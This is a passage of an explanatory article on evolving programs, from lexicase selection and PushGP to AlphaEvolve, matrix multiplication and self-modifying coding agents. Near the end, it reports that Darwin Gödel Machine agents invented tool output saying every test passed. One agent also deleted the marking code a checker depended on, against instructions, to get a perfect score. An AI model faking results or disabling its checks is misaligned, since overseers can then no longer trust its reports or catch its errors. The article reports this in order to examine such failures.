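| The second letter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The first letter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The whole word | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| The middle letter of odd-length words, otherwise nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The last program has the worst total, although it is the only one that finds the middle of a word of any odd length. A tournament of two would pick it one time in 16. Lexicase picks it in 8 of the 24 possible orders, those where "horse" comes first or comes second after "cat". In the other 16 orders, lexicase picks the program that returns the second letter.

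Programs like this are called specialists. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) tested whether they help, using PushGP, a system that evolves Push programs, on eight programming exercises. Before each round of selection, the researchers removed a fixed share of the population with the worst total errors. On all eight exercises, lexicase found a solution less often as they removed more programs. Tournament selection showed no such trend, which is unsurprising, because it rarely chose those programs. It took 3.3% of its parents from the worse half of the population, compared with 7.9% for lexicase.

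Specialists may help by keeping the population diverse, but that can't be the whole explanation. On one exercise, removing the worst programs made the population more diverse, but lexicase did worse. Two of the three researchers had also helped develop lexicase. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) is more critical of the method.

Lexicase needs a small change when errors are decimal numbers, because exact ties are then rare and a single test often determines which program is selected. Epsilon-lexicase therefore keeps every program whose error on each test it considers is within a small margin of the best.

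### When programs grow without improving

Over many generations, programs often become much longer without becoming much better, a problem known as bloat. One common explanation is that useless code protects a program's offspring from random changes, most of which make a good program worse. For example, the program (x + 1) + 0 × (x − 3) gives the same answers as x + 1, but changes inside x − 3 have no effect, so more of its children keep their parent's score. Another explanation is that there are many more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so random changes drift towards longer ones.

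Bloat makes evaluation slower and the final program harder to read. The simplest remedy is to reject any child above a maximum size or depth. Koza warns that fixing the size or shape in advance might rule out the solution, so the limit should be generous.

A developer can also make size part of the score, which researchers call parsimony pressure. If the penalty is too strong, a short, wrong program can beat a correct one. Suppose every node adds 0.2 to the error in the run for x² + x + 1. The exact answer has seven nodes and scores 1.4. The formula x + 1 has three nodes and wins with a lower score of about 1.27. The exact answer beats it only if the penalty is below one sixth per node. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that the choice of selection rule interacts with both bloat and parsimony pressure.

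After the run, a tool can shorten the winning program by deleting pieces at random and keeping each deletion that leaves the results on the training tests unchanged. This doesn't make the search faster, but Helmuth and colleagues report that in earlier work it made programs more likely to pass tests that weren't used in training.

### Thirty-six results that matched human work

Koza and Poli list 36 results that they call human-competitive. A result qualifies if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

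- It matches or improves on a patented invention, or could be patented as a new one.
- It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new at the time.
- It is at least as good as a result in a database kept by recognised experts.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, however it was produced.
- It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better over time.
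- It is at least as good as a result that its field considered an achievement when it was discovered.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

The list includes quantum algorithms, a method for sorting seven items in 16 steps, and controllers that outperform ones set up by widely used engineering rules. Nineteen of the 36 are electrical circuits, which suit the method well because a simulator can measure how far any design is from the target.

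Some of the criteria are much easier to meet than others. One soccer-playing program qualified by finishing in the middle of a field of 34 programs written by people. Fifteen results duplicate or infringe 20th-century patents. Rediscovering a patented design is evidence that the search can reach a design engineers valued, but an engineer could have looked that design up. The list contains only successes, so it can't show how often a typical run succeeds.

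### Success rates on programming exercises

Standard benchmarks give a better idea of reliability. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) collects 29 exercises from introductory programming courses, now known as PSB1. One exercise is to replace the spaces in a text with line breaks and count the other characters. The search uses only examples of inputs and their correct outputs. A run succeeds if it finds a program that passes all of these examples and then a held-out test, usually of 1,000 or more.

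Helmuth and Spector ran PushGP 100 times on each exercise with each of three selection rules. Tournament selection solved 13 exercises at least once, and lexicase solved 22. On the exercise with spaces and line breaks, tournament selection succeeded in 8 runs and lexicase in 51. The third rule, which gives extra credit for passing tests that few other programs pass, also solved 13 exercises. It succeeded most often at finding the smallest of four numbers, in 98 runs, compared with 81 for lexicase.

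An exercise counts as solved here if only one run in 100 succeeds. Lexicase succeeded in at least half its runs on only five exercises. Programs that passed every training example could also fail the held-out test. On an exercise that asks whether one word contains all the letters of another, 14 lexicase runs produced a program that passed every training example, but none of the 14 passed the held-out test. When the only possible answers are true and false, a program can easily give correct answers for the wrong reason.

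By 2021, improved versions of PushGP had solved 25 of the 29 exercises. Helmuth and Kelly (2021) therefore published 25 harder ones in *PSB2*, leaving out any that PushGP already solved more than 60% of the time. PushGP solved 13 of the new exercises, with an average of 10 successful runs out of 100. Each run could create 300,000 programs and test each on 200 examples, a total of 60 million executions. At the average speeds Helmuth and Kelly recorded, a full run would take about 8 to 64 hours, depending on the exercise.

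The developer's choice of ingredients also helped the search. In the Fizz Buzz exercise, a program receives a number and returns "Fizz" if it is divisible by 3, "Buzz" if it is divisible by 5, "FizzBuzz" if it is divisible by both, and otherwise the number itself. PushGP's ingredients included all three words and the numbers 3 and 5, among more than 100 other items. PushGP still had to find a way to combine them, and did so in 25 of 100 runs.

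### Random changes compared with a language model

A language model can attempt the same exercises in seconds. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compared PushGP with OpenAI's GPT-4o on PSB2, with 100 attempts at each exercise. By then PushGP used a form of lexicase that tests each generation on a random quarter of the examples, so it can run four times as many generations with the same number of executions.

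| System | What it received | Exercises solved at least once, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP | 200 examples | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 200 examples | 15 |
| GPT-4o | A description | 13 |
| GPT-4o | A description and 200 examples | 18 |

Together the two systems solved 23 exercises. GPT-4o was usually more reliable. Given both the description and the examples, it was significantly better on 10 of the 12 exercises that both systems solved, and PushGP was significantly better on one.

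Five exercises were solved only by PushGP, but this is weak evidence that random changes can solve problems a language model can't. On four of the five, PushGP succeeded so rarely that the difference was not statistically significant. The answers to all five are decimal numbers or lists. PSB2 has eight exercises with answers of these kinds, and GPT-4o failed every attempt at seven of them, including one that only asks for the straight-line distance between two points. These failures seem more likely to come from a problem with how the experiment formatted or checked the answers than from a lack of ability.

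The results with examples alone are more convincing. In the Fuel Cost exercise, a program must divide each number in a list by 3, round down, subtract 2 and add up the results. PushGP found this rule in 56 of 100 runs, while GPT-4o found it from the examples in 2 of 100 attempts. For finding the middle of a word, PushGP had 75 successes and GPT-4o had 9. So random changes could still compete when the developer had plenty of examples but no description of the rule.

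PushGP could try more than a million programs per run and learn from their scores, while GPT-4o had one try at a time and no feedback, so this comparison did not test random changes against changes proposed by a model. Hernandez and colleagues say a fair comparison would also equalise computing resources, which they left for future work. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at programming.

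Genetic programming is still widely used for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data. These formulas are built from few ingredients, each test takes little computation, and a near miss gets a meaningful score. Larger programs remain difficult to evolve. In an interview in SIGEVOlution's *Volume 19, Issue 1* (2026), the genetic programming researcher Mengjie Zhang names three open problems: better hardware for large searches, new ways to represent large programs, and reuse of evolved code to reduce the computation needed for evaluation.

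Random mutation may also produce more varied programs, since it isn't biased towards code that people commonly write. A language model might keep steering programs towards familiar forms. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) investigates this by having models rewrite programs repeatedly without selection, to see whether the programs become more varied or more alike.

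## Searching with a language model that proposes the changes

Unlike random mutation and crossover, a language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that a programmer might try. Its proposals follow the rules of the programming language, so they are more likely to run, and they can include techniques that the program doesn't yet use. In an example from Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve, the model starts with a program that trains an image classifier. It adds layers to the classifier and replaces the training method, Adam, with AdamW, a variant that keeps the classifier's weights small. Random edits could have made that replacement only if someone had already put AdamW on the list of ingredients.

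The model can be wrong, but the evaluator gives bad proposals low scores. A harder problem is the model's preference for familiar approaches, because the evaluator can't score ideas that the model never proposes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives the kissing number problem as an example. Models often begin by writing the positions of the spheres directly, without building on arrangements that mathematicians already know. Most of the systems in this section therefore try to keep their candidates varied.

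### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to evolve programs that construct mathematical objects. Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible, without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search adds or removes one line at a time and keeps the changes that help. FunSearch instead changes a program that draws the whole network.

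Each call to a language model takes far more computation than adding a line, so this approach can try far fewer candidates. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) suggest that it can still work because searching among programs favours regular solutions. The best network for 50 points has 175 lines, but it is so regular that a short program can describe it. An ordinary search often gets stuck on irregular networks, many of which may have no short description.

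FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a certain kind of grid one can choose with no three in a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins. But it could evolve only one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, required tests to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of model responses. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, allows tests that run for hours on many machines, and needs only thousands of responses.

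### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind describes a cycle that AlphaEvolve repeats after the developer has set up the code.

1. **Mark the code.** The developer adds comments around the blocks that may change. The code inside them is the seed program, which has to run but can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The code outside stays fixed and connects the blocks to the evaluator.
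2. **Build a prompt.** AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database, along with other earlier programs, and puts them in the prompt with their scores. The developer can add equations, research papers or advice. A model can also write extra instructions, which evolve in a database of their own.
3. **Propose an edit.** The model returns the exact lines to find and the lines that should replace them. It can also rewrite a short program completely. The 2025 version used two Gemini models: a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.
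4. **Evaluate in stages.** A new candidate gets a small test first and goes on to harder ones only if it does well. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity.
5. **Store the result.** The new program enters the database with its scores, and later prompts can include it.

Many of these cycles run at once, so AlphaEvolve doesn't have to wait for a slow test to finish before proposing the next change.

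AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older methods to keep the population varied. One is the island model, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange good programs. *CodeEvolve*, by Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), describes an open-source system that also uses islands. The system never copies an island's best program to another island, which helps keep the islands different.

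The other method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features that the developer chooses and keeps the best program of each type. Suppose the features are length and speed, and the best long, slow program scores 0.85 while the best short, fast one scores 0.60. MAP-Elites would keep a new short, fast program that scores 0.65 but not a new long, slow one that scores 0.80, because it compares each program only with the best of the same type.

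Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve's parts by switching them off one at a time. Results got worse when every prompt contained only the seed program, when prompts had no added context, and when a single small model made all the proposals. These tests covered two kinds of problem, with three runs of each setting, so they don't show that every part helps on every problem.

### Multiplying two 4×4 matrices

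A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B by the school method, one works out each entry of the answer C as a sum of two products, which takes eight multiplications in all. For example, c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

- p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
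- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the answer: c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅, c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄ and c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. In p₃ + p₅, the unwanted term a₁₁b₂₂ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus, so it cancels, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's method splits each matrix into four 2×2 blocks and treats each block as if it were a number. That gives seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49.

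A method with 48 multiplications would have the same form. Each product would multiply a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries, and each entry of C would be a weighted sum of the products. Finding such a method means finding 2,304 weights that satisfy 4,096 equations. Each equation requires one term, such as a₁₁b₂₂ in c₁₂, either to appear exactly once or to cancel out.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these weights, rather than evolving the weights directly. The seed program used a standard numerical method, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error in the equations. The evaluator ran each candidate from several random starting points on a set of matrix sizes. For each size, it scored the smallest number of multiplications the candidate reached and the share of starting points that reached it. Including the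 share gave a candidate partial credit for becoming more reliable before it found a new record.

Numerical methods usually end with approximate weights, such as 0.4998, so the evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number. The rounded weights can be checked exactly against every equation, so a successful result contains no rounding error. The prompt also included a note that solutions should be close to whole or half numbers.

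The published program took 15 mutations to produce. Among other changes, the model replaced Adam with AdamW here too, started from smaller weights and added random noise to help the search escape dead ends. It also added a penalty, which grew during the search, for weights far from whole or half numbers. The program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The seed program already used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, so the search didn't have to introduce them.

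AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For example, it lowered the number needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 one from 93 to 90. It did not improve on the record of 23 for 3×3 matrices.

### Forty-eight multiplications in other number systems

In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

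AB = U (U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) W⁻¹.

If U, V and W are fixed in advance, multiplying by them only changes the weights, so each choice turns one 48-multiplication method into another. The 48 products form two families, of 16 and 32, and each family can be generated from a single product. This symmetry made a good choice easier to find. The new weights are all ordinary fractions, so the method works in any number system that allows division by 2.

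It doesn't work in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, but an earlier Google DeepMind system had found a method for that case that uses only 47 multiplications.

The white paper calls AlphaEvolve the first method to reach 48 multiplications for complex matrices, but Igor Kaporin had published a 48-multiplication method in November 2024. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) proves that no choice of U, V and W turns Kaporin's method into one that uses only real numbers. AlphaEvolve's method led to one for ordinary numbers, because it can be converted to fractions, though not to whole numbers.

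### What one fewer multiplication is worth

The saving is about 2% for a single pair of 4×4 matrices. It grows with larger matrices because the method can treat blocks of a matrix as if they were numbers, then split those blocks again. A 4,096×4,096 matrix allows six levels of splitting.

| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Multiplications for 4,096×4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | 68.7 billion |
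| Strassen's method | 49 | 13.8 billion |
| The 48-multiplication method | 48 | 12.2 billion |

For n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows in proportion to n^2.8074 with Strassen's method and n^2.7925 with the new one. Much lower exponents are possible in theory. Moran and colleagues give the current record as about 2.3713, but many of the methods with low exponents would save time only on astronomically large matrices.

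Additions take time too, and the new method needs more of them. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, by Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), counts every operation. For large n, the best 2025 version takes about 7n^2.7925 operations, compared with 5n^2.8074 for the best version of Strassen's method. By these formulas, the new method takes fewer operations only when matrices have more than about 6.7 billion rows. The 2026 paper reduces the coefficient from 7 to 5.67, which lowers the break-even point to about 4,500 rows. The formulas leave out smaller terms and the time needed to move data in memory, so the break-even point on a real computer could be very different.

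Fast methods can also magnify a computer's rounding errors. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) give a version that was almost always more accurate than the other fast methods they tested on random matrices. It took mathematicians more than a year to make AlphaEvolve's result more practical.

### Results on other mathematical problems

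Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be the best possible. The improvements were often small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems that led to discoveries and advised on how to state them.

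On many of these problems, each candidate was itself a search program with a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Early in a run, the programs that did best made large changes to a poor construction, while later ones specialised in fine adjustments. The final construction can therefore depend on a series of programs, so running only the last one from scratch might not reproduce it.

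Gómez-Serrano and Tao then joined two Google DeepMind researchers on a larger study, by Georgiev and colleagues, that tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. The researchers reported the failures too, and said that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. AlphaEvolve did best when small changes to a program produced small changes in its score.

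They also asked for programs that solve a problem at every size instead of one. This was harder, but it produced some of the most useful ideas. The finite field Kakeya problem is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for it. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. A construction for a related problem inspired a new paper by Tao.

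### Results that Google reported from industry

Some of AlphaEvolve's commercial results are harder to check than a set of weights, because outsiders can't rerun them. The figures in this table come from Google DeepMind's own review of May 2026.

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | A model found workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14% |
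| Simulating molecules on a quantum computer | Circuits with 10 times less error than earlier optimised ones |
| Predicting the risk of natural disasters | 5% higher accuracy across 20 categories |
| Storing data in Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing for each piece of data saved |
| Modelling forces between atoms, at the software company Schrödinger | Training and use about four times as fast |

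The review doesn't say how many searches failed, so it can't show how likely a new customer is to get similar results.

The 2025 white paper describes one industrial use in more detail. Google's data centres have to assign jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if it has processor time to spare. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the machines that have room for a job. If the job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

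−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

A job that would take half of a machine's processor capacity and half of its memory gets a score of −3. If it would take half the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. The rule therefore favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly, which avoids using up one while much of the other sits idle. Google tested the rule on recent data that the search hadn't used, then put it into service throughout its data centres. By Google's measurements, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

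The white paper also reports faster training for Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve itself uses.

### Open systems

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most independent comparisons use open systems such as OpenEvolve. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, another open system, is designed to find good programs with fewer candidates. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) explain its main methods in *ShinkaEvolve*.

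One way to choose parents is to rank the programs by score and give the program at rank r a chance proportional to 1/rᵅ. With four programs and α = 1, the chances are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. When α is 0, all four have the same chance, and when α is very large, the best program almost always becomes the parent. Another method also lowers a program's weight as it gains children, so a program with four children has one fifth of the weight it would have with none.

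ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program with the stored ones before testing it. If the code is very similar to an existing program, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system can reject the program without testing it. Finally, ShinkaEvolve learns which of several language models to use. A model gets credit when its program scores higher than both the parent and the seed program, and large improvements count disproportionately.

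Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The system beat AlphaEvolve's published result with 150 candidates.

Assumpção and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and their own CodeEvolve with the same language models and evaluation budgets. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of the nine, but nobody outside Google knows what those results cost to produce. With a smaller open model, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve on two circle-packing problems at about a tenth of the cost of using Gemini models. These tests may favor CodeEvolve, because developers often know how to get the best out of their own system.

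Other systems also train the language model during the search. They use the score as a reward and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to propose high-scoring changes. ThetaEvolve (2025) does this with open models, and TTT-Discover (2026) trains a model on the problem it is trying to solve. This approach requires access to the weights and enough computing power to train the model.

ThetaEvolve's published results on two problems about bounds in analysis were much better than CodeEvolve's, but the systems' budgets weren't matched, so this comparison can't show how much the training helped. Gideoni and colleagues also list the ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover papers among those that compared systems given different prompts.

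### Can simple methods do as well?

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether such elaborate methods are necessary by trying two much simpler ones. The first samples many programs independently from a model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, adding a random selection of the programs that ran successfully to the next round's prompts. Neither method gives high-scoring programs a better chance of becoming parents.

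They ran both methods and ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per method on each problem. This table shows six of the problems. The AlphaEvolve figures are the published ones, which probably came from a much larger budget.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Random rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
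| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Points that avoid small triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres around one sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The random rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and the independent programs did so on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so a second set of runs might give different totals. The simple methods also used a strong Gemini model for every program, while ShinkaEvolve divided its budget between that model and cheaper ones.

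The simple methods also did well on some other tasks. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contests when each method could produce only 50 programs. The random rounds beat a specialised system called AIDE in six of ten machine-learning competitions, but the independent programs matched or beat it in only two.

One of the three researchers works at Sakana AI, another did part of the work there as an intern, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, so this doesn't look like an attack by a rival.

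The first of two further experiments suggests that the prompt matters more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles includes the best known result and hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. All three runs with this prompt reached the result that Lange and colleagues had reported, but only one of three did with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. Some of ShinkaEvolve's apparent efficiency may therefore have come from the hints.

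The second concerns how people set up the problem. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in this study reached the same value. The researchers then rewrote the problem to allow a wider range of functions and make the search easier. After that change, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement almost 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

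The strongest evidence against the criticism comes from tests in which developers removed parts of their own systems. AlphaEvolve did worse at matrix multiplication when it always started from the seed program, and Assumpção and colleagues found that CodeEvolve's parts worked best together. These results partly fit with the criticism. The random rounds also build on earlier programs, so their success suggests that elaborate rules for choosing those programs may add little on many problems, not that a search can do without earlier programs.

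A small budget may also hide real differences. On the kissing number problem, every method in the $20 comparison fell far short of AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger budgets. They cite a later study of searching for mathematical proofs by Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in which a very simple method was also competitive with AlphaEvolve when hundreds of dollars were spent per experiment. But nobody has run a matched comparison on a problem like 4×4 matrices, where the solution needed a long series of changes.

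### Choosing a model, budget, seed and number of runs

A cheaper model can be better value than the most capable one. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much to read text and a thirtieth as much to write it. On an autocorrelation problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach a good result, so it cost less than a seventh as much overall. Beating the best published bound cost only a few dollars. But on a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some searches that used only expensive models did worse than searches that occasionally used a cheap one, perhaps because its suggestions added variety. A user could start with a cheap model and bring in a stronger one if progress stops.

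The budget has to cover the tests as well as the model. If each candidate runs for 1,000 seconds on one processor, 1,000 candidates need about 278 hours of processor time. Georgiev and colleagues got good results sooner with 20 parallel processes than with two, but used more model calls in total. A user with a deadline may therefore prefer more processes, though someone who mainly wants to save money can run fewer for longer.

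AlphaEvolve needed only a plain numerical method as its seed program to reach 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but for some other sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the seed. A strong seed can also narrow a search, as it did with the spot-instance scheduler, so it makes sense to try both a simple seed and a strong one in short runs.

Several runs are usually better than one, because the same set-up can succeed in one run and fail in the next. If each run has a one-in-three chance of success, three runs have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, and eight have about a 96% chance. ShinkaEvolve succeeded in one of three runs with the plainer prompt, which is too little data to estimate its chance of success well.

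When scores are noisy, trying more candidates also makes it more likely that the winner scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they evolved programs that call a language model several times to answer competition maths questions. The chosen programs scored more than 10 percentage points lower on new questions, while asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5 points. The new questions were probably harder, which would explain some of both drops. Gideoni and colleagues recommend retesting the best 20% of candidates on a larger set of questions before choosing one. By their estimate, this costs half as much as using the larger set for every candidate.

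## Letting a program rewrite itself

In the searches described so far, the candidates changed but the software that ran the search stayed the same. People who say that a program "builds itself" may mean this kind of search or something stronger.

| What "builds itself" can mean | What changes | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A search builds some other program | The candidates | The evaluator, the language model and the outer loop |
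| An agent edits its own code | The agent's tools, instructions and working methods | The evaluator, the language model and the outer loop |
| A system speeds up the making of its successor | The software used to train the next model | The current model, the evaluator and people's decisions about what to train |

An agent here is a language model with ordinary code that lets it run commands and edit files. The outer loop is the code that picks parents, calls the evaluator and stores the results.

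A coding agent that gets better at editing code may also get better at editing itself, and faster training may lead sooner to a model that finds the next speed-up. By contrast, a better load balancer doesn't help OpenEvolve find an even better one.

### Changing only after a proof

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program starts with axioms that describe its code, its hardware and its utility function, which is a formula for what it should achieve. While one part works on problems, another searches for a proof that some rewrite would increase the expected utility. When it finds a proof, the program makes the change.

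The proof has to show that changing now is better than continuing to search. The machine therefore never accepts a small gain if it can predict from the axioms that doing so would prevent a larger one later.

This guarantee has limits. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine must pass over some helpful changes. The machine's proofs also cover only the utility function somebody wrote. For most changes to real software, nobody knows how to prove that they help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that suits one set-up but confuses an agent in another.

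### Changing after a test

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then tests the new agent on programming tasks, instead of relying on a proof. It repeats every step after the first.

1. Start: the archive, which serves as the population, holds one simple coding agent. The agent can run commands, and can view or overwrite whole files.
2. Select: the outer loop picks parents, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
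3. Diagnose: a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. Modify: the parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
5. Test: the child tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, it must also have solved more than 40% of the first 10.
6. Store: the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

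An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children gets the selection weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so it is more likely to become a parent. An agent that solves only 20% still has a small chance of being chosen.

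### Gains on two benchmarks

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, up from 20.0% for the original agent.

A second experiment ran the agents on OpenAI's o3-mini and tested them on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. The score on the tasks that guided the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but scores used to select an agent tend to overstate how good it is. On the full benchmark, the score rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

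A human developer might have made many of the changes. The agents became able to view a range of lines and to replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and asked a model to pick the best. The ancestors of the top-scoring agent on SWE-bench included two that scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

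Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent makes every change, better agents appear but never make the next edit themselves. That version still achieved 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement on SWE-bench, and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Most of the gain therefore came from an ordinary search for better agents, and self-modification added the other 11 and 10 points. Removing the archive reduced the improvement far more than removing self-modification did.

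Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result is fairly stable. On SWE-bench, one run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The versions without self-modification or the archive cost about $10,000 each, so the full system also had more than twice the budget.

The researchers then ran the finished agents with other models, without evolving the agents further. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the tasks with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code, while o3-mini's score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues also count these Polyglot results as evidence of generality, but gains of about one point are weak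 support.

Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a smaller gain over the original agent's 20.0%.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

The agents sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool they had never run, including reports that every test had passed. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these invented records could later mislead the agent, which took them as genuine.

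Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve a solution. Their code marked the record of every real tool call, and a checker looked for the same marks in the model's own text, where they would reveal an imitation. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with methods such as removing invented output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that made the marks, against explicit instructions. The checker could then no longer detect imitations, but the underlying problem remained.

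The checker never changed, and the agents couldn't see it while they edited themselves, but it relied on records that the agents' code produced. A developer who lets an agent edit itself therefore has to keep both the evaluator and the evidence it relies on out of the agent's reach. The researchers caught this case by reading the archive's history of changes. They report that such cheating was more common when the agents could read the checking code.

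### Letting more of the system change

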